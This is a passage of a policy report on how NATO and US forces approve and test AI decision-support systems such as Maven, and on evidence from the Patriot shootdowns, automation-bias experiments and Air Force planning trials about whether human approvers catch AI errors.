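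A new theatre can invalidate the case without any change to the software. The detector that was right 98% of the time in the balanced test was right only 31% of the time among civilian traffic. The ministry requires projects to analyse and mitigate differences between where they tested a system and where they will use it. Different rules of engagement could also affect the command procedure and the legal conditions. If every trained officer leaves after six months, the headquarters also has to show that the replacements can catch errors equally well.

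Other changes are gradual, such as the enemy moving its launchers into barns or a sensor deteriorating. The American manual requires programmes to have a monitoring plan and criteria for when a fielded system needs another operational test. Testers must also support ways to detect changes in the data and to return the system to an earlier version or a safer mode. Returning to an earlier version carries some risk, because officers may have got used to the new one.

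All this takes time, and American policy now pushes strongly for speed. The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. Its AI strategy lists test and evaluation, certification and authorizations to operate among the "blockers" to eliminate. A board that meets monthly can waive requirements that are not set by law. The department argues that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment".

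Updating models quickly has safety benefits, because an old model may keep making errors that a new one would avoid, and the enemy won't wait for the next trial. But the 30-day target leaves little time to test people. The planted-error trial for Heron's 5% limit would fit, but a trial for a 1% limit would take more than ten days of round-the-clock work, not counting the time to fix any problems. If another model arrives a month later, the headquarters has to start testing again.

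The strategy could also reward the wrong behaviour. Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use the AI and how it affects the mission, so an officer who accepts every recommendation would look like an enthusiastic user.

In Britain, the ministry's directive warns that continuous release can build up "technical debt", because developers are already writing the next version while the last one is still being tested. One compromise would be to release new models quickly for summaries and routine planning but keep the tested version for strikes. The new model could run on the same data, with its recommendations hidden from officers, while automated tests compare the two. This would show where the models disagree but not how officers respond to the new one, so the headquarters would still need a trial with officers before switching.

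### American test guidance and the people to apply it

DoD Manual 5000.101, in force since December 2024, contains some of the most detailed public requirements for testing people together with military AI. Testers must evaluate whether users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves its expected performance range, and whether they can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm to the mission. These evaluations come close to measuring meaningful human control, though the manual sets no pass marks. The manual defines workload as how much work the system can handle, so a project that followed the definition literally might not measure how busy the officer is.

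The larger gap is that the manual does not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning. The Department of Defense intends to add them when test procedures mature. Meanwhile, the 2026 strategy calls for AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and for giving three million staff access to leading commercial models. A version of Heron built on a language model would still come under general test policy, but its testers would have no AI-specific procedure.

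In a guidebook on developmental testing, done while engineers are still building a system, the Department of Defense (2025) encourages assurance cases, continuous and adversarial testing, and certification for individual tasks. The guidebook is for autonomous systems, but certifying individual tasks would suit Heron well. The department could approve Heron for ordering second looks by drone months before approving it for recommending strikes.

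In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations on weapons testing, including involving testers earlier, testing iteratively and getting continual feedback from users. These practices would reduce the conflict between testing and rapid release, because testers could find problems while developers were still working on the software. The department fully agreed with seven recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

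The department has fewer people to oversee such work. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which wrote the AI manual, independently oversees tests that the armed services carry out. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, though the number later rose to 45. The cuts eliminated the directorate that handled policy and emerging technologies, which may make it harder to extend the manual to generative AI.

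According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the number of programmes under the office's oversight also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some had finished testing or been cancelled. Each authorised civilian post still had almost four programmes to cover, compared with about two before the cuts. Staff told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, some outside their expertise, and that this increased the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. GAO did not identify a case of this happening.

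Fast-moving projects get the least oversight. In February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 projects in the "middle tier" of acquisition, a route designed to field equipment quickly. The office's staff worried that the services could use this route to avoid operational tests that the law would otherwise require.

The department's work on responsible AI is also behind schedule. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's implementation plan were incomplete in April 2026. The council that shares good practice between the department's organisations did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

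Outsiders can now see less of the testing that remains. By August 2026 the test office had removed its public reports from its website, including some that had been available for years, and put them behind a login that requires a department access card. An official said the reason was that adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). That concern is plausible, but a British official checking an American detector now depends more on what the US government chooses to share.

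## How was NATO's Maven Smart System approved?

NATO has announced several approvals for its AI command system, the Maven Smart System NATO (MSS NATO), but has published little about the tests behind them. The American company Palantir makes the software and also supplies a version to US forces. Defense Daily's *NATO Acquires Maven For Military Planning And Operations Office* notes that an American agency manages the US version. American contracts, tests and strikes are therefore poor evidence of how NATO approved or uses its own version.

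MSS NATO connects the alliance's command and control systems so that staffs can work from shared data. According to Forsal.pl's *NATO stawia na AI Palantira*, a Polish summary of a report in The Times, the system tracks allied forces on NATO's eastern flank, detects Russian movements, finds gaps in the defences and recommends which units to move. In a conflict it would also help choose targets. In the river-crossing headquarters, it could combine the shared map with Heron's recommendations.

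NATO's military headquarters describes the Maven Smart System as a platform that supports any AI model. It names models from the French company Mistral AI and from Meta as examples, and plans to add others. The headquarters has not published which model does which job, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model that summarises reports also helps to choose targets.

### From purchase to full technical capability

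The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which buys and runs much of the alliance's technology, completed the purchase on 25 March 2025 for Allied Command Operations (ACO), which plans and conducts NATO's operations. According to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), the process took six months from outlining the requirement to acquiring the system, making it one of the fastest purchases in NATO's history. An analyst quoted in RUSI's *Nato acquires AI military system from Palantir* (2025) called this pace "insane by defence standards", since software usually takes years to buy, certify and deploy, and is out of date by then.

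The allies agreed to buy from Palantir without a competition. Rozouvan, in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*, quotes a representative of ACO's headquarters, SHAPE, who said Maven was already "active and proven" across nine NATO nations. That is a reasonable argument for buying a mature product, but it is weaker evidence of how well NATO's staffs would supervise it. NATO has not disclosed the price. The Vanguard USA's *Palantir says NATO battlefield AI has no kill switch* (2026) mentions a report of 480 million euros, which may have been confused with a $480 million contract that the US Army awarded Palantir in 2024.

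Staffs first used the system in May 2025, during Exercise STEADFAST DETERRENCE. NATO also planned to demonstrate it that spring at the Coalition Warrior Interoperability Exercise, where allies check that their systems work together. But an official told Rozouvan that, for technical reasons, it would not be officially tested there alongside other systems.

In August, more than 100 people attended training at NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway, with separate versions for general users and developers. Joint Warfare Centre (2025) reports that US Army Colonel Arnel David, who directs SHAPE's Task Force Maven, expected the next exercise, STEADFAST DUEL 2025, to be ACO's first real test of the technology. STEADFAST DUEL 2025 was the first NATO exercise to train all three joint force commands at once.

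By March 2026, SHAPE and one of those commands, Brunssum in the Netherlands, were using the system, and another, Norfolk, was about to receive it. *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System* (Rozouvan) quotes Norfolk's deputy commander, Vice Admiral James Morley, as saying, "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us." He wanted AI to improve decisions under clear constraints.

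The system reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June 2026, according to SHAPE's account in the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* left out the word "technical", while Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* called the milestone "initial operating capability" in November.

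Full operational capability normally implies that the planned users have the equipment and are trained to use it. SHAPE's phrase is narrower, and SHAPE said the system was still to be introduced more widely across ACO's subordinate headquarters. By 30 November everyone in ACO had access, and NATO expected to extend the system to the rest of the organisation.

### What remains a human task

NATO's most specific statements about the work people do concern the preparation of exercises. Allied Command Transformation's *AI in Audacious Training* (2026) describes a tool in MSS NATO that drafts an exercise's storyline and the events participants must deal with. Planners then refine the draft. During the exercise, another tool proposes the opponent's next moves. Exercise staff review, edit and approve what the AI produces, and the command stresses that people keep ownership of the design. The stakes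 are fairly low, since a bad draft might spoil an exercise but would not cause deaths.

NATO has been less specific about targeting. On 23 November 2026 Secretary General Mark Rutte stressed the need to keep human control over decisions made with AI, according to Cotidianul's *Inteligența artificială schimbă regulile războiului*. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the task force's AI chief, gave a different emphasis in AFCEA's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. He said machines must communicate directly with other machines and "the human can only get involved when they have to", while the human keeps enough agency to change the outcome of a fight that is going badly. This is close to having a human on the loop, but Lubecke was describing where land warfare is heading, not a rule for using the system today.

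NATO's announcements of the purchase and the June milestone do not specify who must approve a target in MSS NATO or what that person must check first. NATO's targeting doctrine, which requires a legal assessment, still applies, so the omission does not show that targets go unchecked.

Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, writes that parts of Palantir's platform can be automated to the point where an operator approves a target and the software connects the sensor to the weapon. NATO may not have configured its version this way. If it did, the operator's approval would matter more, because fewer people would handle the target afterwards.

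People also decide how the system may use their country's data. If a nation supplies an image that it does not want used for targeting, Lubecke can attach a tag that keeps the image out of the targeting tools. The tag enforces that decision more reliably than a warning in an email would. It works only if someone tags the image correctly and the tag carries over to information taken from the image, such as a sentence in the morning summary.

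### What the four kinds of approval cover

**Operational requirement.** NATO has documented that the system met its requirements, but not what they were. On 26 June 2026 NCIA's acting chief operating officer, Bart van Miert, wrote to SHAPE's vice chief of staff that MSS NATO had met all of ACO's requirements. This was an assurance to the system's user from the agency that bought and delivered it. SHAPE may have made its own checks before accepting this, but it has not published any.

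The requirements might limit how many errors officers may accept, or they might cover only functions and data connections. The exercises do not show which. SHAPE reports extensive testing over the previous year, but the only tested functions it names from STEADFAST DETERRENCE 2026 are automated scripting and the responses of the opposing force, both of which help to run an exercise. Success at these tasks is weak evidence that an analyst would notice if the software labelled a school bus as a launcher.

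The security approval is the clearest. NATO's Security Accreditation Board fully accredited the system to run on the alliance's classified network. In AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*, David said his team had earlier obtained authority to operate on the secure network in under six months, which he called a record.

David said the full accreditation allowed NATO to use the system "for everything, including exercises, missions, and activities". The accreditation covers network security and does not certify that the AI's advice is good or that officers can supervise it. NATO has not published its conditions or an expiry date. NCIA's *NATO Software Factory revalidated as trusted platform for secure digital delivery* (2026) describes another system that was accredited in 2022 and had its accreditation renewed in February 2026. The renewal confirmed that the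 system still met NATO's security standards.

**Responsible AI.** Leaders of NATO's AI projects must periodically assess their own work against the Principles of Responsible Use, and MSS NATO seems to fall under that rule. NATO's announcements about the system do not mention such an assessment. The project team may well have completed one, perhaps with the unpublished toolkit that NATO developed with the Pentagon. NATO has good reasons to keep the details secret, since a list of the system's weaknesses would help an enemy, but it could safely publish the date of the assessment, the version it covered and whether anyone outside the project checked it.

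The public evidence on human factors consists mostly of user feedback and plans. A data manager at the Joint Warfare Centre said that his team could show users a working example within days, and that this contact helped the team decide where to use AI and where the work needed "a human touch" (Joint Warfare Centre, 2026). Involving users this early is good design practice. During the exercise LOYAL LEDA 2026, a small team also tried an AI agent that wrote exercise events, and used the trial to identify the agent's constraints.

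In May 2026, a month before the system reached full technical capability, two NATO training centres were still drawing up a plan to compare the new way of preparing exercises with the old one. The possible measures were the time needed to write events, the number of versions planners could produce, response delays during an exercise, staff workload and the reuse of material. Planners would also judge the quality of the generated events. None of the proposed measures counts how many of the AI's mistakes staff catch.

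Exercise planning would be a convenient place to start. The centres could plant errors in the drafts, such as a brigade that appears in two places at once, and record how many the planners find. NATO may already have run similar trials for targeting and kept the results classified. But SHAPE did not mention a human factors evaluation in the June announcement, so outsiders can't infer from it that the system passed one.

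### The case for speed

David argues that NATO is "drowning with data" and needs software that connects all its systems, because an AI model with access to only one cannot give a commander the whole picture. His team of eight connected 15 systems in less than a year. Lubecke contrasts this with NATO's older effort to link allied networks, which began with problems in Afghanistan and has made slow, difficult progress for a decade. He also notes that some of the world's most combat-experienced soldiers now serve in hostile countries, and hopes the allies can make up for this by sharing data quickly.

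David's method is to get equipment into the field early and let soldiers connect it, play with it and break it. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads Allied Command Transformation, has warned that NATO will certainly lose a war if it slows everything down.

Much of this argument is persuasive. A staff that shares one accurate map will probably make fewer mistakes than one that copies positions between incompatible systems by hand, and early use with real officers exposes problems that a paper review would miss. However, this is a better case for early trials than for not measuring human performance. If the task force could get a security authorisation in under six months, it could probably also fit in a few weeks of trials with planted errors.

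In November, David was in Britain to lead an AI wargame, which Forces News called the alliance's first of its kind. His main complaint was about the "frozen middle", his term for officers of about his own rank who would rather keep using PowerPoint. Some of these officers are no doubt just attached to old habits. Others may have seen the software make mistakes and have good reason to be careful. The task force would need to know how often the system is wrong, and how often staff notice, to tell the two groups apart. The system's total of 10,000 users shows that it is popular, or at least available, but doesn't measure how well they use it.

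### Dependence on one supplier

Several European governments have been reluctant to rely on Palantir for their own forces. France tried out its own command system, Arcadia, in a NATO exercise in June 2026, as Ruitenberg (2026) had reported it would. Euronews (2026) reports that Denmark, which had signed a seven-year deal with Palantir, was looking for local replacements, and that Germany's military did not want to give industry staff access to its national database. These national decisions do not affect NATO's approval of MSS NATO, though French and German officers at SHAPE may have to work with the system.

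The worry grew in October 2026, after disruptions to Ukraine's access to an American satellite service. Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's British and European business, responded that neither the company nor the US government could switch off NATO's system, and that customers could run the software without Palantir's help. David also says that NATO owns the data, keeps it on its own servers and controls every software update.

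These assurances address a sudden shutdown, but they are less helpful if NATO has to repair or improve the software for years after a dispute with the supplier. Accounts also differ on who controls the code. A Palantir employee told AFCEA that the alliance owns all of the system's software, but according to the 2025 EurAsian Times article *NATO Acquires “NATO MSS”, An AI-Enabled Warfighting System*, the company keeps control of key components, which could make independent audits difficult. The contract would presumably settle this, but it is not public. For human oversight, the important question is whether NATO's testers can inspect the software to find out why it made a mistake.

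NATO also needs to be able to work without the system. Mosley told The Times that every screen in SHAPE's operations centre would show Palantir's software. If so, officers who lost confidence in the software during a crisis would struggle to switch it off. Kunertova recommends that NATO maintain secondary systems and rehearse with them, which would make it realistic to shut down the main one.

### Changing models and review time

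Vandier sees no real competitor to Palantir today. In The Wald Brief's *Can Europe Escape Palantir?*, he suggests reducing the dependence by making companies' systems interoperable, so that allies can change suppliers when they are dissatisfied. Maven can already run different AI models, which provides some of this flexibility. But staff would need more retraining and retesting if the models changed often.

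NATO has not published which changes to the system would reopen an approval, a question that will come up often as applications are added. Staff had built almost 50 new applications on the platform by June 2026, and David expected hundreds of people to be building them by the end of the year. NATO had also just chosen ten prototypes, from 425 proposals, to connect to the system. An application that ranks targets needs a much stricter check than one that schedules briefings, even if both run on the same accredited platform.

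The most specific public concern about review time comes from the attack on Iran, in which US forces used Maven widely. Kort.news' *NAVO omarmt omstreden AI-systeem van Palantir* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Dutch broadcaster's report, reports that the attackers hit 5,000 targets in 96 hours. It cites the academic Jessica Dorsey, who calculated that this left an average of 70 seconds to verify the information on each target.

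This figure is the total time divided by the number of targets, so it would be the actual review time only if a single team had checked every target, one after another, around the clock. Twenty teams working in parallel would have had about 23 minutes for each target. Some reviews may also have taken place before the attack began. Dorsey's concern about the pace is still reasonable, because the number of teams is not public. The same calculation for MSS NATO would require the number of targets it proposes in an hour and the number of officers who review them. NATO could have recorded both during its exercises but has published neither.

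## Do people keep control when they work with these systems?

NATO has not published how often its staff notice Maven's mistakes, so evidence about human oversight has to come from other sources. The most worrying cases are from 2003, when the American air-defence system Patriot shot down two allied aircraft with trained crews at the controls. Researchers have since measured how readily people follow wrong advice from a machine, mostly in short experiments with students or the general public. The US Air Force has also compared plans written by military staff with plans generated by software. There appears to be no public study of officers who worked in an AI-enabled headquarters for weeks under attack.

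### The Patriot shootdowns

Late on 22 March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Early the next month, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005).

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* summarises the British inquiry. Patriot's software classified objects partly by their flight path. As the Tornado descended towards the runway, it matched the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The symbol for one appeared on the Patriot crew's screen. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado's identification equipment had failed and no answer came. The crew believed a missile was heading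 for their radar and fired in self-defence.

By the usual definition, the Patriot system had a human in the loop. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* notes that the manufacturer, Raytheon, described it as automated with a human override. The crew could have held their fire, but they had only about a minute to decide and very little to check the screen against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

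The crew's training made them less likely to wait. It focused on generic threats instead of those specific to Iraq, and did not prepare them to identify false alarms. The army also taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, so it would be somewhat unfair to blame the shootdown on individuals who relied on it too much. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that the accident had no single cause.

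Major General Michael Vane, head of the US Army's air-defence branch, was more critical of Patriot crews. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, he was concerned about a "lack of vigilance", poor awareness of what the displays showed, and "unwarranted trust in automation". At his request, a team from the Army Research Laboratory spent much of 2004 reading documents, interviewing people and watching crews train. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the laboratory, later wrote *Patriot Wars* (2017) about the army's experience with the system. He attributes the two shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures.

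Better training proved hard to deliver. When a unit later trained on a Patriot software upgrade, it completed the training events, but individuals and crews did not meet their performance objectives. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* describes a desktop trainer that the army developed to introduce less experienced crew members to complex situations.

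The shootdowns are strong evidence that trained people can approve a fatal error in combat, but they do not show how often this happens. Investigators studied them because they went wrong, and there seems to be no public count of how often crews rightly ignored the display. The two aircraft accounted for 18% of Patriot's engagements in that phase of the war, though a US advisory board called the system's missile defence a "substantial success", according to SpaceNews. Patriot's software also applied criteria that engineers had written, whereas the launcher detector learned from examples. The crew would have faced much the same difficulty with a trained model, however, because they had to judge a symbol within a minute and had no good second source to check it against.

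People can also make fatal mistakes by distrusting a machine. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

### Experiments with the public and with cadets

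In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether the aircraft in each of ten pictures was friendly or hostile. People had seven or ten seconds to compare the wings and tail with a guide, and some of these features were partly or completely hidden. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was wrong about half the time.

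People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after about 20% of the AI recommendations. The figure was 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. If they are right, a one-day AI course could make a staff officer more likely to follow the software.

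This is only moderately good evidence of automation bias. The percentages include cases where people were right to change their answer because they were wrong and the advice was correct. The participants were also bad at telling the aircraft apart. In untimed practice rounds, they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5, when guessing would have produced 2.5, so they had little reason to prefer their own answers to the advice.

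A follow-up study is more relevant to a headquarters because it tested future officers. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which a careful person could work out the right answer from the picture.

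| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Rounds in which people switched to the AI's wrong answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Estimated rate when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9% is a share of all these rounds, including the half or so in which the AI was right. For a commander who wants to know what happens when the software is wrong, 8.3% is the better figure. It is less than half the public's rate but still exceeds the 5% limit in Heron's draft requirements. It also leaves out cadets who had made the same mistake before they saw the advice. Judging a plan is also much harder than comparing a wing with a picture.

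Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%. They conclude that both groups were more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice. These figures probably exaggerate the problem. Correct advice appeared in about half the rounds, so cadets would have had to reject it nearly nine times in ten to reach 44.4% of all rounds. The most likely explanation is that the figure includes people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The researchers note that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the AI.

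The cadets also responded strongly to labels. They changed their answer 8.5% of the time when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and 4.6% of the time when told that its testing was still under way. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but they had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. In a headquarters, such a label usually reflects real testing, and officers are sensible to consider it. But an officer who hears that a system has full accreditation may trust its advice more even if the accreditation covers only network security.

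It is unclear why the cadets did better than the public. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that this training may help. But the cadets were also much better at the task, took part three years later than the public, and volunteered in return for a little course credit. Fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. The cadets' advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI. However, background in AI had no significant effect of its own, which casts some doubt on the idea that AI education made the difference.

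### The Air Force's DASH trials

In 2025 the US Air Force tested planning software in three trials called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). It reported that AI made planning seven times faster in the first trial without causing more mistakes. The second, held that summer, concerned how to attack a set of targets with the available aircraft and weapons. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds, which works out to about 400 times faster per plan.

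Some of the software's plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude, who was involved in the project, said the errors were subtle, such as failing to account for the right kind of sensor in certain weather. Reviewers need more expertise to find such errors than to find obvious ones. The U.S. Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), rated the software about as accurate as people. Both accounts could be correct, since the staff probably made mistakes too.

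The number of solutions may be a bigger problem than the error rate. Two of the companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An officer who spent one minute on each solution would need five hours for a single problem. If 90% of the solutions were valid, 30 of the 300 would be faulty. The headquarters would need more software to reduce 300 options to three or four, and the officer would never see most of what that software discarded.

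American, Canadian and British personnel took part in the third trial, in September 2025. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48% of which were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable. The organisers saw no hallucinations, the false or irrelevant output that language models sometimes produce.

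The comparison favours the software in several ways, which Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting warship, and about 20 pages to read first. Some participants were junior, and one had no experience of electronic warfare. Participants also had to use unclassified approximations of the systems and data they knew. The developers of the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and converted the written guidance into a form the tool could use. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

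The public accounts compare the best tool with people in general, and do not give the number of participants or the results of the weaker tools. They are good evidence that software can produce workable plans quickly when people have prepared the data well. They are much weaker evidence about oversight, because the Air Force has not published how many of the software's faulty plans people noticed. If 97% of plans are workable, about one in 33 is faulty. Checking a plan is often easier than writing one, but staff whose own plans work only half the time may not recognise the faulty one.

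Participants came to trust the tools more. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who had been sceptical, told Henley that some of the output was "about 80% solutions" and made a good starting point. Her trust seems reasonable, since she also knew the plans were imperfect, but it does not show how many of their errors she caught.

Later trials have not filled this gap. Ohlund again reported faster decisions after an experiment in May 2026, but he said the data analysis was still under way (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*). The organisers of another trial collected workload data, according to ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, but the published account contains no figures on how many errors people caught.

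There is even less evidence for language models. Ohlund warned that they may lack knowledge of military jargon and acronyms, but there appears to be no public controlled experiment that counts the errors officers catch in a language model's plan. The emergency simulation described earlier had only three experts, far too few to answer the question.

### Explanations, training, delay and a second reviewer

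Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people think critically about an output and verify it independently. Explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. If the launcher detector's explanation is that it recognised a launch rail, an analyst may become more convinced without checking. A second image from a different angle would let her verify the detection.

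Experts on a 2023 panel also saw a trade-off in how much information systems should give their users. In *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023), Jurriaan van Diggelen argues that people who cannot explain how a system reached its answer may follow it blindly, but those who get too much information may not have time to consider it. He favours brief explanations and suggests showing the pros and cons of several options to encourage users to be more critical. This is expert opinion that the panel did not test.

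The evidence for training is encouraging but indirect. The cadets made fewer errors than the public, but nobody randomly assigned them to receive AI training or go without it, so something else may explain the difference. The Tornado case shows that the content of training matters, because the Patriot crew had completed their training and it may have made the accident more likely. A course for Heron's officers should therefore include many false alarms and wrong recommendations, as well as instruction in using the software.

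There is even less evidence for a forced delay, in which the software makes a person wait before approving. The Tornado inquiry's conclusion about waiting supports the idea, but it concerns a single case. Waiting would have helped there because the aircraft's changing flight path would have provided new information. An officer who must look at the same picture for another thirty seconds may learn nothing. In the aircraft experiments, everyone had to answer before seeing the advice, which may have made them more careful. No group saw the advice first, so the results do not show whether answering first helped.

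No experiment described here tested a second reviewer. Any benefit would depend on whether the two reviewers miss the same errors. If each misses 20% of errors and their misses are unrelated, both will miss 4%. If they look at the same symbol on the same map, they may miss nearly the same errors, and the second will add little. People also influence each other, and the cadets changed their answers about as often for a human analyst (6.1%) as for an AI (6.5%). A second reviewer should therefore use a different source where possible and reach a conclusion before hearing the first reviewer's.

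### Trust and what practitioners recommend

Chiou and Lee doubt that better information alone will lead people to rely on AI appropriately. Research on trust in automation has usually assumed that operators will decide well if they get the right facts at the right time. Chiou and Lee agree that facts matter, but point out that too many options and too much information wear people out. A tired officer may then leave the work to the machine and stop feeling responsible for it.

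Chiou and Lee suggest also judging AI by its "responsivity", or how well it anticipates what people need and responds usefully as the situation changes. A responsive system would have the resources for its task or warn people when it did not. It would detect when someone had missed a signal, make the division of work clear, keep track of its surroundings, and put the commander's goals ahead of an individual user's. For example, if an analyst had accepted 20 detections without opening an image, a responsive launcher detector might prompt her to inspect the next one. Chiou and Lee found support for their criteria in earlier research but had not yet tested them with users, so it is unproven whether responsive systems would help people catch more errors.

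*Finding Pathways for Human-Machine Teaming in Command and Control at operational level*, from NATO's Command and Control Centre of Excellence (C2COE), describes a workshop at which small groups discussed how to bring human-machine teaming into headquarters. Participants wanted training in how the whole system of people and machines works, and wargames that include AI. They warned that people would lose skills that the machines took over, and one question that came up was what exactly humans can do better than machines. The centre published its findings as *Towards Improved Pathways for Human–Machine Teaming in Command and Control* (2026).

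The workshop's organisers also note that people and AI may gradually come to think alike. They recommend regular outside checks and scenarios that bring out different views. If Heron's officers have learned from Heron what a good plan looks like, their agreement with one of its plans is weak evidence that the plan is good.

Two of the workshop's other suggestions are riskier. Some participants wanted to start using the software at once and learn on the job. That is reasonable for briefings and exercises, but staff who learned this way during targeting would discover some of the software's faults through mistaken strikes. The organisers also proposed more fluid roles and changes of authority. This could help an overloaded staff, but it might be hard to establish who had been in charge after a bad strike.

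*Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit from the AutoPractices Project at the University of Southern Denmark, draws on surveys, interviews and workshops with 49 people from different professions and all regions of the world. It defines human agency as the capacity to understand a system and reasonably foresee its effects, to deliberate and decide in time, and to act in a way that affects how the system is used. The Tornado's destruction shows why all three matter. The Patriot crew could have acted by holding their fire, but they had barely enough time to deliberate and did not understand that the software could mistake a landing aircraft for a missile.

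The toolkit mainly recommends setting limits on a system's use early in its life, keeping developers and users in contact, training people continuously, and turning the listed practices into concrete plans. In the river-crossing headquarters, regular contact would let analysts tell the developers that the detector keeps confusing farm trailers with launchers. The toolkit and the workshop are both based on informed opinion, and neither measured whether its advice reduces errors. However, their emphasis on understanding a system's limits fits the findings of the Tornado inquiry.

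### Is a human approver a sufficient safeguard?

The evidence suggests that human approval is not "sufficient" if that means the approver will stop nearly all serious errors. The Tornado's destruction shows that a trained crew can approve a fatal mistake, and even the cadets sometimes switched from a right answer to a wrong one on a fairly simple task. In the earlier example, Heron made about 29 serious errors a day. Officers would accept two or three of these a day at the cadets' rate of 8.3%, and about five at the public's rate. These numbers are only illustrative, because accepting a bad plan is different from misidentifying an aircraft.

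The same evidence shows that approvers can be useful. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer less than one time in ten. They had already formed their own view, and they could compare the picture with a guide. The Patriot crew, by contrast, had a symbol on a screen and an electronic query that went unanswered. Approvers are therefore a much better safeguard when they have independent evidence to check, and a headquarters should be wary of counting an approval as a safeguard without such evidence.

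Gregor Pavlin, another member of the 2023 panel, pointed out that when AI detects objects, people who use the information later can still catch its errors, but they have much less opportunity to do so when it chooses an action. On this reasoning, Heron's recommendations need a stronger check than the launcher detector's output, even if the two make mistakes equally often.

Accountability is a good and separate reason to have an approver, but it does not make the approver better at finding errors.

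### Does human review mainly cost time?

Software can save time even when people review its plans. The 19 minutes people took in the third DASH trial were spent writing plans, not reviewing them. If the software needs one minute and an officer spends ten minutes checking its best plan, the headquarters has a reviewed plan after 11 minutes, eight minutes sooner than when people wrote the plans. Checking 300 plans would take much longer, so the number of options a tool presents should depend on how many its users can review.

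Review can also save time. A plan that uses the wrong sensor for the weather may fail, and the staff will have to start again with less fuel and a more alert enemy. Sometimes review can save lives. The Tornado's crew would probably have survived if the Patriot crew had waited a little longer.

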